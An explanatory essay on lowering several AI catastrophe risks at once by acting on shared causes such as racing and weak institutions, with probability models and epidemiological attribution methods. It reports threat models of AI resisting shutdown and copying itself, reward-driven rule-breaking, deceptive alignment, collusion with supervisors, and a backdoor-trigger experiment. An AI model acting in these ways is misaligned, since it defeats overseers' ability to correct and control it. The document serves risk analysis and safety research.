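# Reducing many AI catastrophe risks at once by acting on their shared causes

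## The several routes to catastrophe and the idea of acting on what they share

Researchers describe several ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to civilisation-wide disaster. Most proposals for prevention address one at a time, such as better training methods to keep AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals, screening of DNA orders to prevent engineered diseases, or treaties on autonomous weapons. Another approach is to find and change conditions that make several of these disasters more likely, such as haste or rivalry between companies.

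The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes of different sizes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, uses it for disasters that harm roughly a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity could recover, and reserves "existential" for permanent losses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides permanent losses into human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous. None of these disasters has happened, and the case for each rests partly on present evidence and partly on extrapolation.

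### Five routes

Most of the scenarios in the literature follow one of five routes.

The best-known route to catastrophe is loss of control to misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers never intended. In this scenario, an AI system copies itself onto computers around the world and resists every attempt to switch it off. It needs neither consciousness nor hatred of people to do this, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible for the system to reach once it is switched off. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite present-day systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds to power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely the worst case is.

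One route to catastrophe is people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm. A terrorist group could, for example, use an AI assistant to make a disease that its members could not have made alone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people by releasing poison in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. AI could give groups with such motives the means to act on them. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-discovery system to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

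A small group or a state could also use AI to seize power. A government could use AI to watch every citizen and automate the enforcement of its orders, and so become impossible to remove. Grey and Segerie note that the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage both required people to shift existing power structures, and that many such changes might never have happened if earlier rulers had had these tools.

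Competition over AI could lead to war even if the AI systems work perfectly well. A state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead might strike the rival's data centres first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons for doubt, since it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes a faster version, a "flash war" in which automated weapons escalate a small incident much as trading programs drove the stock market crash of May 2010.

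The last route, gradual loss of human influence, needs no dramatic event. Companies, courts and ministries hand decisions to AI systems one by one, each time for a sensible reason, until people have neither the skills nor the positions to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not a catastrophe, because people may keep the right and the ability to reverse it; it becomes a catastrophe when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

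### Why closing one route may not be enough

A disjunctive risk comes about if any one of several things goes wrong. For example, a traveller misses a flight if the alarm clock fails, the train is late, or the passport is still at home. A conjunctive risk comes about only if several conditions all hold, as when a burglar has to get through two locks on the same door. One good lock is enough to keep the burglar out, but a traveller with a reliable alarm clock can still miss the flight because of a late train or a forgotten passport.

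AI catastrophe as a whole is disjunctive if any of the five routes can lead to it. Each route alone looks more conjunctive, since several things must all happen. Sienicki and Sienicki break a typical route into a chain in which something goes wrong, the effects spread, and attempts to intervene and then to recover fail. Breaking a necessary link closes that route, but little can be concluded from this about the total risk. They warn that anyone making claims about overall risk must also examine the alternative routes and the vulnerabilities that the routes share.

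If engineers learned to build AI that always does what its owner wants, that would remove much of the danger of losing control. But such AI would also serve a terrorist or a dictator better than before, and a rival state would have the same reasons to fear it. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

There may also be routes that nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues described their examples of malicious use as "only those we can foresee", and wrote that AI might help to create dangerous technologies that people cannot yet imagine. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue against dismissing what is hard to picture, noting that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. This kind of argument can go too far, since it would justify worry about anything at all. But it does give a reason to prefer,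 other things being equal, a measure whose benefit does not depend on having a complete list of routes.

The traveller can reduce several risks at once by setting out an hour earlier. This makes up for a late train, leaves time to go back for a passport, and helps with a long security queue that the traveller had not considered. It doesn't help if the alarm clock fails. Leaving early changes a shared cause, which is a condition that makes two or more routes more likely and would make them less likely if somebody changed it. How much this helps has to be calculated from how much of each risk the condition accounts for.

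### Soares's argument and the reply to it

One early statement of the idea for AI came from an argument for pessimism. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares explained why he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was more than 90% likely to cause ruin within his readers' lifetimes. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about such systems for many years. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) begins with a premise behind this pessimism, which is that once anyone can build AGI capable of science and engineering, it will probably outperform human intelligence by a wide margin, either immediately or very soon after.

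People had told Soares that his view seemed to require an improbable run of bad luck. He thought they had it backwards, and that survival requires the run of luck. He listed what has to go right, in three groups:

- In the world at large, some way of using AGI to protect humanity must exist, and a leading developer must know of it and accept it. That developer must have enough time, which probably means either a lead of several years or rivals who deliberately hold back. Governments must not act in ways that wreck the attempt.
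- In the technical work, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of this before they have an AGI to study.
- Inside the organisation that gets there, managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under intense pressure of time, heed warning signs, and keep the technology from leaking.

Ten such conditions with a 50% chance each would leave about one chance in a thousand of survival, if they were independent. Soares conceded that they are not, because a civilisation able to solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the rest. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. He added that his whole argument could fail if humanity soon came to handle AGI far more competently than it seems to handle anything else.

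Soares did not expect that to happen. He cited the United States' response to COVID-19, in which he said the federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. One commenter defended some of these decisions as a way to ration scarce supplies and information, but granted that Soares's general claim about incompetence mostly held. Others rejected the defence. A single crisis is also weak evidence for a general trait. Another reader objected to the form of the argument, because a list of requirements, however long, does not show that nothing outside it will intervene. For example, AI progress might stall for decades, or alignment might turn out to be easy. Soares called the list a toy model and gave some probability to its being entirely wrong.

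The most relevant reply accepted Soares's premises and argued that if everything depends on competence, people should work on making humanity more competent at everything that affects the outcome: policy, development, deployment and coordination. The commenter asked whether Soares thought this was basically impossible, perhaps because an AI system that could greatly improve human planning might itself be dangerous, and because better judgement among some developers would not stop a careless one. The commenter thought the task was "only very hard", because the tools for better reasoning would improve as AI did. Another commenter thought the answer depended on timing, and that institutions would not change fast enough if AI that could greatly improve them arrived less than about three years before AI that threatened everyone.

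Soares's list is almost entirely about loss of control. He left out misuse because, if the relevant people had cleared all the other hurdles, he would trust them to be reasonable about what remained. This implies that meeting the conditions for avoiding loss of control would also reduce the risk of misuse, which is a different route to catastrophe. But that is only his judgement, and a government that is good at controlling AI might also be the one that uses it to stay in power.

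### Routes and causes in the standard lists

Published lists of AI risks rarely separate the ways disaster could happen from the conditions that make it more likely. One of the best-known classifications, by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2023, names four sources of risk: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use and rogue AIs describe disasters, but a race between companies or a careless laboratory harms people only by leading to something else. The paper describes how competition pushes a company to save money on information security, a model leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. The "AI race" category also includes things other than the race itself, namely automated warfare and growing dependence on AI.

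Two years later, Grey and Segerie separated three categories of risk (misuse, misalignment and systemic risks) from "risk amplifiers", which are competitive pressure and several other conditions that make every category worse.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |
| Misuse for mass harm | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Seizure of power | Malicious use | Systemic risks |
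| War | AI race | Misuse (autonomous weapons) |
| Gradual loss of influence | AI race | Systemic risks |
| Conditions behind the routes | AI race, organizational risks | Race dynamics, accidents, indifference, collective action problems, unpredictability |

Other sources divide the risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects earlier schemes, including one that uses misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, and another that separates only decisive from accumulative catastrophes. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists the categories of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with loss of control under malfunctions and no heading for racing. The number five is therefore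 a convenience. The mixing matters in practice because a reader who takes "AI race" for one danger among four may give it a quarter of the attention, when it is important because of its effect on the other three.

### The candidate causes and what the proposal needs

Four conditions recur in this literature as possible shared causes. Racing, or race dynamics, is the pressure on developers or states to cut back on safety because a rival may get ahead. Too little time means that AI capabilities advance faster than people can test the systems, learn to control them or adapt laws to them. Weak institutions are companies and governments that fail to notice a problem, misjudge it or act too late. Poor coordination means that everyone would accept a precaution if the others took it too, but nobody can rely on the others to do so. The four conditions overlap, since racing leaves less time and coordination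 is the obvious remedy for racing.

People propose three kinds of action, or levers, against these shared causes. A slowdown deliberately reduces how fast AI capabilities advance, or stops the advance entirely in the case of a pause. Agreements between companies or states bind them to limits that none would keep alone, provided each can check that the others comply. Greater state capacity gives governments the staff, expertise, information, money and legal power to carry out their decisions.

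Acting on a shared cause can lower several risks at once only if the cause contributes strongly to more than one route. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that misaligned AI, harmful use by people, breakdowns inside organisations and deployment under competitive pressure may have different causes and may call for different safeguards. There must also be people who can change the cause in the time available, a point on which Soares and his commenter disagreed. Finally, changing it must not raise the risk on one route as much as it lowers the risk on another. The Center for AI Safety recommends restricting access to the most dangerous AI models to protect against misuse, but warns on the same page that control of AI by a few could produce the most severe inequality of power in human history.

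## How to calculate what a shared cause contributes

The benefit of changing a shared cause depends on how likely the cause is to be in a harmful condition and how much more dangerous each route to catastrophe becomes when it is. A small probability model can combine these two factors. The numbers used in it here are illustrative, not estimates of the real risks.

### One cause and five routes

Suppose that a shared cause can be in a bad state or a good state. For racing, the bad state could be one in which the leading developers skip safety tests to stay ahead of each other. The bad state has probability q. In the bad state, route i leads to catastrophe with probability aᵢ, and in the good state with probability bᵢ. Within each state the routes are independent, so news of a war would not change anyone's estimate for misuse. The formula is:

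Total risk = q[1 − ∏(1 − aᵢ)] + (1 − q)[1 − ∏(1 − bᵢ)]

The symbol ∏ multiplies together the terms for all the routes. Each product is the chance of escaping every route, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe. The formula averages this chance over the two states, weighted by how likely each state is.

Suppose there are five equally likely routes to catastrophe and q is 0.5. If the link between the cause and the routes is strong, each route might have a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe in the bad state and a 2% chance in the good one. In the bad state, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, so the chance of catastrophe is 67.2%. In the good state, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of catastrophe is 9.6%. Because q is 0.5, the total risk is the average of the two, 38.4%. If the link is weak, the chances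 for each route might be 13% and 9%, and the same steps give a total risk of 43.9%.

| | Strong link | Weak link |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each route in the bad state | 20% | 13% |
| Chance of each route in the good state | 2% | 9% |
| Chance of each route overall | 11% | 11% |
| Total risk | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Saved by removing one route | 5.0 points | 6.8 points |
| Saved by halving q | 14.4 points | 3.1 points |
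| Saved by removing the bad state altogether | 28.8 points | 6.3 points |

Each route has an 11% chance in both cases, so a forecaster who studied the routes one at a time would find no difference between the cases, even though the better policy differs. With a strong link, halving q reduces the overall risk almost three times as much as removing a route. With a weak link, removing one route reduces the risk more than eliminating the bad state.

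Total risk rises linearly with q. With a strong link, lowering q by one percentage point lowers total risk by about 0.58 points, so lowering q from 50% to about 41% reduces total risk as much as removing one route. With a weak link, each point off q lowers total risk by only 0.13 points. These comparisons don't account for the effort needed to change the cause, which may be far greater than the effort needed to close a route.

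The bad state can make some routes less likely. Suppose the link is strong but one of the five routes is reversed, with a 2% chance in the bad state and a 20% chance in the good one. This could happen if ending a race left a single government in control of the technology, making it easier for that government to seize power. Halving q would then save 8.4 points instead of 14.4. Closing the reversed route would save 9.6 points, more than halving q or closing any of the other four, because the reversed route is most likely in the good state, when the others are least likely.

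### Closing the routes one by one

With a strong link, closing the first route saves 5.0 points, the second 6.1, the third 7.4, the fourth 9.0 and the last 11.0. The savings grow because closing a route helps only when no other route would have led to catastrophe, which is more often the case when fewer routes are open. Halving q at the start therefore saves more than closing two routes but less than closing three.

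Closing later routes saves more even without a shared cause. With five independent routes of 11% each, closing the first would save 6.9 percentage points and closing the last would save 11.0. A strong shared cause makes the increase steeper, because in the bad state some other route is quite likely to lead to catastrophe.

People seem to find this kind of arithmetic difficult. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget among several independent risks when survival requires escaping all of them. A risk should get more money the lower its ratio of current survival chance to the improvement a given sum would bring. For example, if the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance of survival becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

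In the first of their experiments, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They correctly put more money where it would reduce a risk the most, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. In a forum post about the paper, Elga pointed out that officials may decide better if they compare whole plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, than if they compare measures one at a time. Comparing whole plans also suits shared causes, because their benefits do not fit under any single risk.

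A commenter on the post pointed out that the effect is small when all the risks are small. Elga agreed, and calculated that if the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement against the more dangerous one is worth only 10% more than the same improvement against the other. If every route in the strong example were ten times less likely, the first closure would save 1.02 points and the last 1.10. So the order of closing matters a good deal if each route has a 20% chance in a bad world, but very little if the chance is 2%.

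### Correlation between routes and between safeguards

If the five routes were independent, with an 11% chance each, the total risk would be 44.2%. The weak link lowers this slightly to 43.9%, and the strong link lowers it to 38.4%. The total falls because linked routes are more likely to happen together in the same world, which leaves more worlds in which none happens.

The comparison keeps each route's probability at 11% and changes only how the routes are correlated, so it is not a reason for comfort. Removing the shared cause would also lower each route's probability to 2%, which would bring the total down to 9.6%.

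Correlation has the opposite effect on stacked safeguards, where a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Suppose one route has five safeguards that each fail 11% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together about once in 62,000 cases. If the safeguards share a cause as strong as the one in the example, they all fail about once in 6,250 cases, ten times as often. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if they were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

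Both effects follow from inequalities that Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, proved at Boeing's research laboratories. They studied variables that are "associated", which roughly means that they tend to rise and fall together. For associated events, they showed that

P(all happen) ≥ ∏P(each happens)

P(none happens) ≥ ∏P(each does not happen)

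Routes that become more likely in the same bad state are associated in this sense. The lower inequality means that people's chance of escaping every route is higher than the product of their chances of escaping each one. For safeguards, the upper inequality means that the chance of all of them failing is higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

Huseby and Dahl explain in *STK3405*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oslo, that engineers who wrongly assume independence will underestimate the reliability of a machine that stops when any one part breaks, and overestimate the reliability of one that stops only when every part breaks. Most machines combine both arrangements, and for these there is no general rule for which way the error goes. AI risk also combines them, because any one of several routes is enough to cause a catastrophe, but each route may have several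 safeguards. Multiplying all the probabilities as if they were independent could therefore give a total that is too high or too low.

Nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards, as when a flood reaches all the backup generators. To estimate how much this matters they often use the beta-factor model. If a safeguard fails with probability Q, a fraction β of those failures comes from causes that also disable the other safeguards, and the rest are separate. For two safeguards:

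P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q at 1% and β at 10%, both safeguards fail about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. A third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help, because the chance of a shared cause disabling all of them would still be 0.1%. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β from the equipment's design and operation, so the result still depends on expert judgement.

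The beta factor fits safeguards better than it fits routes. A flood takes out every generator, but a race between developers only makes each route more likely, and in most bad worlds any particular route still does not happen. This keeps the correlation between routes low. The correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always occur together, is for two equally likely routes

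q(1 − q)(a − b)² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

where p is the overall chance of each route. With a strong link this is 0.0081 ÷ 0.0979, or about 0.08. Most researchers would call a correlation of 0.08 negligible, yet removing its cause would prevent three quarters of the total risk. A small coefficient therefore does not show that a shared cause is weak. The coefficient does fall to 0.004 for the weak link, but telling 0.08 from 0.004 would take hundreds of observations, and there have been no AI catastrophes to observe.

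### Attributable fractions and component causes

The "three quarters" is an attributable fraction, a measure that epidemiologists use for questions such as how much lung cancer is due to smoking. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it as

AF = [P(D) − P(D | unexposed)] ÷ P(D)

where P(D) is the average risk of a disease in the whole population and P(D | unexposed) is the risk among people without the harmful exposure. In the AI example, D is catastrophe by any route and "unexposed" means the good state. The strong link gives (38.4 − 9.6) ÷ 38.4, or 75%, and the weak link gives 14%.

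Levin's formula, which *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* applies to shift work, gets to the same answer from the share of people exposed, p, and the relative risk, RR, which is how many times likelier the disease is among them:

AF = p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]

With a strong link, catastrophe is seven times as likely in the bad state as in the good one. The bad state has a probability of one half, so the fraction is 3/4.

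A policy will usually reduce a cause without removing it. For this case *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a study of smoking in Canada, uses the potential impact fraction:

PIF = [∫RR(x)P(x)dx − ∫RR(x)P′(x)dx] ÷ ∫RR(x)P(x)dx

Here x is the level of exposure, P(x) is how common each level is now, and P′(x) is how common it would be under the policy. With only two levels, the integrals become sums, and halving q in the strong example prevents 37.5% of the risk. The general form also covers causes that vary by degree, as racing surely does.

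These fractions give a rough test for choosing between the two kinds of work. With five equally likely routes, closing the first removes at most a fifth of the total risk. Halving the probability of the bad state removes half of the attributable fraction. So if a shared cause accounts for more than 40% of the risk, halving its probability reduces the risk more than closing one route does. When the total risk is high, a smaller fraction may be enough, because closing the first route then removes much less than a fifth.

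The fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose two causes, racing and weak institutions, each have a 50% chance of being in a bad state, independently of each other. Each route has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if both causes are bad and a 2% chance otherwise. The total risk is 24.0%. Removing either cause lowers it to 9.6%, so each has an attributable fraction of 60%, and the two add up to 120%. Removing both causes prevents no more than removing one, so it is enough to act on whichever is easier to change.

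Kenneth Rothman's theory of component causes (1976) explains why this happens. According to *Types of causes*, an *Educational note* on epidemiology, a disease usually has several sufficient causes, each a set of component causes that together produce the disease. In a younger woman, the set that causes a heart attack may include smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man may have a heart attack without either. Removing any one component stops that set from causing the disease. Levine describes a heart attack that doctors could attribute to either high blood pressure or high cholesterol, and notes that the choice is often arbitrary.

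A shared cause, in these terms, is a component that appears in combinations on several routes. If S is the bad state, each route can be written as

Routeᵢ = Bᵢ or (S and Aᵢ)

where Aᵢ is whatever else must go wrong alongside the bad state, and Bᵢ covers the combinations that do not need the bad state at all. Removing S breaks every combination that contains it, including combinations on routes that nobody has thought of. It leaves every Bᵢ as it was. In the strong example these remaining combinations produce the 9.6% risk of the good state.

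Some epidemiologists want shares that add up to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* achieves this by assigning shares to combinations of causes instead of single causes. In the example with two causes, 60% would go to racing and weak institutions together and 40% to everything else. Levine agrees with an older argument by the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that dividing up responsibility among causes that act together is meaningless. When choosing which cause to act on, the effect of removing each one matters more than how responsibility is divided. *Unraveling Causality* similarly distinguishes between asking why something happens, which component causes help to answer, and asking what would happen if something were different.

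### Ord's existential risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to threats to humanity's whole future in *The Precipice* (2020). He took it from research on the global burden of disease, which counts ill health by illness but also by causes that cut across illnesses, such as smoking and alcohol. The EA Forum's *existential risk factor*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for discussing how to do the most good, defines such a factor as one that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as one that lowers it. To measure a risk factor F, Ord compares the total risk as things stand with the risk if the factor were gone:

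Contribution of F = P(X) − P(X | F removed)

where X is an existential catastrophe. This is the top half of the attributable fraction, and in the strong example it is 28.8 points.

Ord's example is war between great powers. He put the existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guessed that a tenth of it would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other in that time. That makes the contribution of great-power war more than one percentage point, which Ord thinks is larger than that of all natural risks combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. He invited readers to disagree with his guess. Expressing risks and risk factors in the same unit makes it possible to compare, for example, preventing war with detecting asteroids. But the risks and risk factors can't all be added together, because the contribution of war already includes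 deaths from engineered diseases or AI systems that a war would bring about.

Broader definitions of a risk factor generally produce larger attributable fractions. A factor defined as "humanity does not take existential risk seriously enough" could account for nearly all of the risk, but it would be of little use. Levine describes the same problem in medicine, where being over 15 years old would have an attributable fraction of 100% for breast cancer. "Weak institutions" is open to this objection if it covers every way companies and governments could have done better, but less so if it means something narrower, such as a regulator without the staff to test AI systems.

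### Causing and predicting

A condition can predict several routes to catastrophe without causing any of them. Yellow stains on the fingers predict lung cancer, but washing them off does not prevent it. The *Educational note* quotes the epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld's 1957 definition, by which a factor causes a disease if reducing exposure to it also reduces the disease. By the same test, a condition is a shared cause of AI catastrophe only if reducing it also makes several routes less likely.

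One condition that fails this test is the difficulty of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If alignment is very hard, loss of control is more likely. So is gradual loss of human influence, because companies and ministries would be handing decisions to systems with the wrong goals. A forecaster who does not know how hard alignment is should therefore raise or lower the estimates for these two routes together, and the formula could describe them with the same q, a and b as before. But q would then measure the forecaster's uncertainty about a fact that no lever changes. Research could reveal how hard alignment is, or solve it, but a treaty cannot make it easier in the way that it might make a race less intense.

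Soares thought humanity's competence connected the conditions for survival, so success with one AI problem may predict success with others. But we can't tell from this alone how much would improve if, for example, governments hired more experts.

Treating a correlation as causal can overstate how much a lever would reduce risk. Suppose that only half of the strong link is causal. When a lever moves the world out of the bad state, the risk from each route then falls from 20% to 11% instead of to 2%, because something else about that world, such as a boom in AI investment, keeps the danger high. Halving q would save 5.8 percentage points instead of 14.4, which is barely more than closing a single route would save. A forecaster who looked only at how often racing and disaster occur together would still expect the full 14.4.

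Even for a real cause, the benefit depends on how people change it. Levine argues that an attributable fraction shows how much disease is preventable only if some specific measure would remove the extra risk and change nothing else. Reducing obesity through better diets would affect deaths very differently from reducing it through widespread liposuction. A race to build AI could end because governments signed a treaty, because one company won, or because investors lost their money. These endings would leave quite different chances of war and of a seizure of power, so the values of b have to be estimated separately for each lever.

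A cause with a large fraction may also be hard to change. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns against ranking causes by their fractions alone, because the fractions do not account for the technical, social, economic and ethical obstacles to prevention.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula includes only one cause, but the real candidates affect each other. Four causes that can each be good or bad give sixteen possible states of the world, and a forecaster would need a probability for each state and for every route within it. The usual textbook conditions for attributable fractions, which Levine repeats, require that removing one factor leaves the others unchanged. That requirement is very unlikely to hold for AI.

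Causes can affect one another, so estimating the benefit of acting on each one separately can give a total that is too low or too high. If ending a race also gives researchers more time, an estimate that considers only racing will understate the benefit. But if the estimate already includes the extra time, adding a separate benefit for it counts it twice. Progress on one cause can also make another worse, as when a delay by the leading developer allows more rivals to catch up and join the race.

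The model also assumes that the state is drawn once and then stays good or bad, whereas real conditions change from year to year. An agreement that pauses a race for two years lowers q only for those two years. If the race then resumes, the agreement may only have postponed much of the risk.

Routes can also trigger each other, which breaks the assumption that they are independent within each state. The EA Forum's *compound existential risk* gives an example that begins outside AI, where climate change increases international tension and so sets off an AI race. Within AI, a limited war could lead generals to deploy poorly tested systems, or a terrorist attack could give a government an excuse to take emergency powers and keep them.

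The formula measures the chance of at least one catastrophe, so if the first event is already a catastrophe, anything it triggers makes no difference to the total risk. But if the first event is too small to count as a catastrophe and makes another route more likely, the model underestimates the benefit of preventing it. For example, a war that killed relatively few people would add little to an estimate of the risk of catastrophic war, even if its main effect was to make loss of control much more likely.

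## How strongly the routes are linked

Acting on shared causes is a good strategy only if the real links between causes and routes are closer to the strong example than to the weak one. The literature contains many reasons to expect links, and the table gives one for each pair of route and cause, though these entries are arguments rather than measurements. "Weak" marks a cause that probably makes little difference to the route, and "uncertain" marks one that could make the route either more or less likely.

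| | Racing | Too little time | Weak institutions | Poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Developers skip safety tests | Capabilities outrun methods of control | Managers miss or ignore warning signs | Careful developers cannot count on others to hold back |
| Misuse for mass harm | Weak: hasty releases and leaks help attackers, but attackers exist anyway | Defences such as vaccines come too late | Police and regulators miss the attackers | One lax country can supply attackers everywhere |
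| Seizure of power | Uncertain: rivalry excuses secrecy, but rivals also check each other | Courts and parliaments adapt too slowly | Uncertain: weak courts cannot stop a ruler, but a weak state is a poor tool for one | Uncertain: opponents fail to unite, but joint control also concentrates power |
| War | States strike for fear of falling behind | Weak: leaders have less time to negotiate | Leaders misread a rival's intentions | Rivals cannot trust each other's promises |
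| Gradual loss of influence | Weak: competition among AI users is enough | People delegate before they see the effects | Governments lose the means to reverse course | No company can afford to hold back alone |

Loss of control is plausibly linked to all four causes, and war to three. The link to seizure of power is doubtful, because rivals, divided authority and even a clumsy bureaucracy can obstruct a would-be ruler.

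One general argument for strong links is based on the number of organisations that could cause a disaster. In an undated introduction to AI governance, the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals points out that one careless developer, even a well-meaning one, may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The danger then depends on how many organisations can deploy dangerous AI, how strongly they are tempted to, and how long it takes before somebody learns to deploy it safely. The team argues that most of this reasoning also applies to misuse, since a single group with a biological weapon could devastate the world, and to the erosion of human values under competition. They conclude that restraining competition is "robustly valuable". This would link three of the five routes, though the case rests only on argument.

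### Safeguards that fail together

Dung and Mai looked for a narrower kind of link, between different safeguards against loss of control. They took seven techniques for aligning AI and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged each of the 49 combinations by argument, without running experiments. The conditions are:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that making an AI system safe requires.
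- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- AI systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour, which researchers call deceptive alignment.
- AI systems collude with the systems that are supposed to supervise them.
- Training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally. This is known as emergent misalignment.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
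- A model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways, for example by behaving well only in situations that resemble the training.

| Technique | How it works | High safety tax? | How many of the other six conditions defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the well-rated ones | No | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Another AI system does the rating, following written principles | No | 6 |
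| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to outdo its supervisor | No | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to, say, dishonesty | No | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |
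| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the result | Yes | 1 |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are cheap because they fit into how companies already train their models. They share five of the six conditions. The sixth, collusion, does not threaten RLHF because people do the rating. A company that used all three methods would therefore be much less protected than one with three independent safeguards.

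Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions, but Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. They think private laboratories are unlikely to accept these drawbacks, for fear of falling behind. If so, racing makes companies spend less on safety and also pushes them towards safeguards that fail together, which a nuclear engineer would call a larger beta factor.

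Representation engineering is an exception to this pattern because it is cheap and fails under only two conditions, deceptive alignment and dangerous generalisation. The other three cheap techniques also fail under both of these conditions.

Two of the seven conditions are partly social. Extreme or sudden gains in capability cause four of the techniques to fail, and an unwillingness to pay causes two more to fail. Only representation engineering is affected by neither. Slower progress would help some of those four more than others. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training fail when a model is far more capable than the one supervising it, so smaller steps between generations would help. RLHF and debate fail when AI becomes too capable for people to judge its work, even if it does so gradually.

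The paper's table lists iterated amplification as safe from deceptive alignment and collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both, which would give it three problems instead of one. Extreme capabilities also count against Scientist AI in the text, but the table has a question mark there. Following the text in both cases would make the expensive techniques look less safe and leave the cheap ones unchanged.

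The scores are also coarse, because Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, which could mean 2% or 90%. Two techniques can therefore share a condition and still rarely fail at the same time. Dung and Mai do cite one experiment on joint failure. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and showed that three standard safety methods together could fail to remove it.

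All seven techniques are safeguards against loss of control, so the paper is evidence about that route and not about links between routes. Some of the same training teaches chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a shared failure might make misuse easier too. But even if a safeguard failed completely, we would learn little about whether two governments were about to go to war.

### Expert estimates and risk models

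Links between routes are harder to study, because a researcher has to ask about combinations of events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, but asked about each risk separately. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, first if organisations took no new measures and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could revise their own.

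| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are high partly because the broad definition of catastrophe included anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also acknowledge that specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

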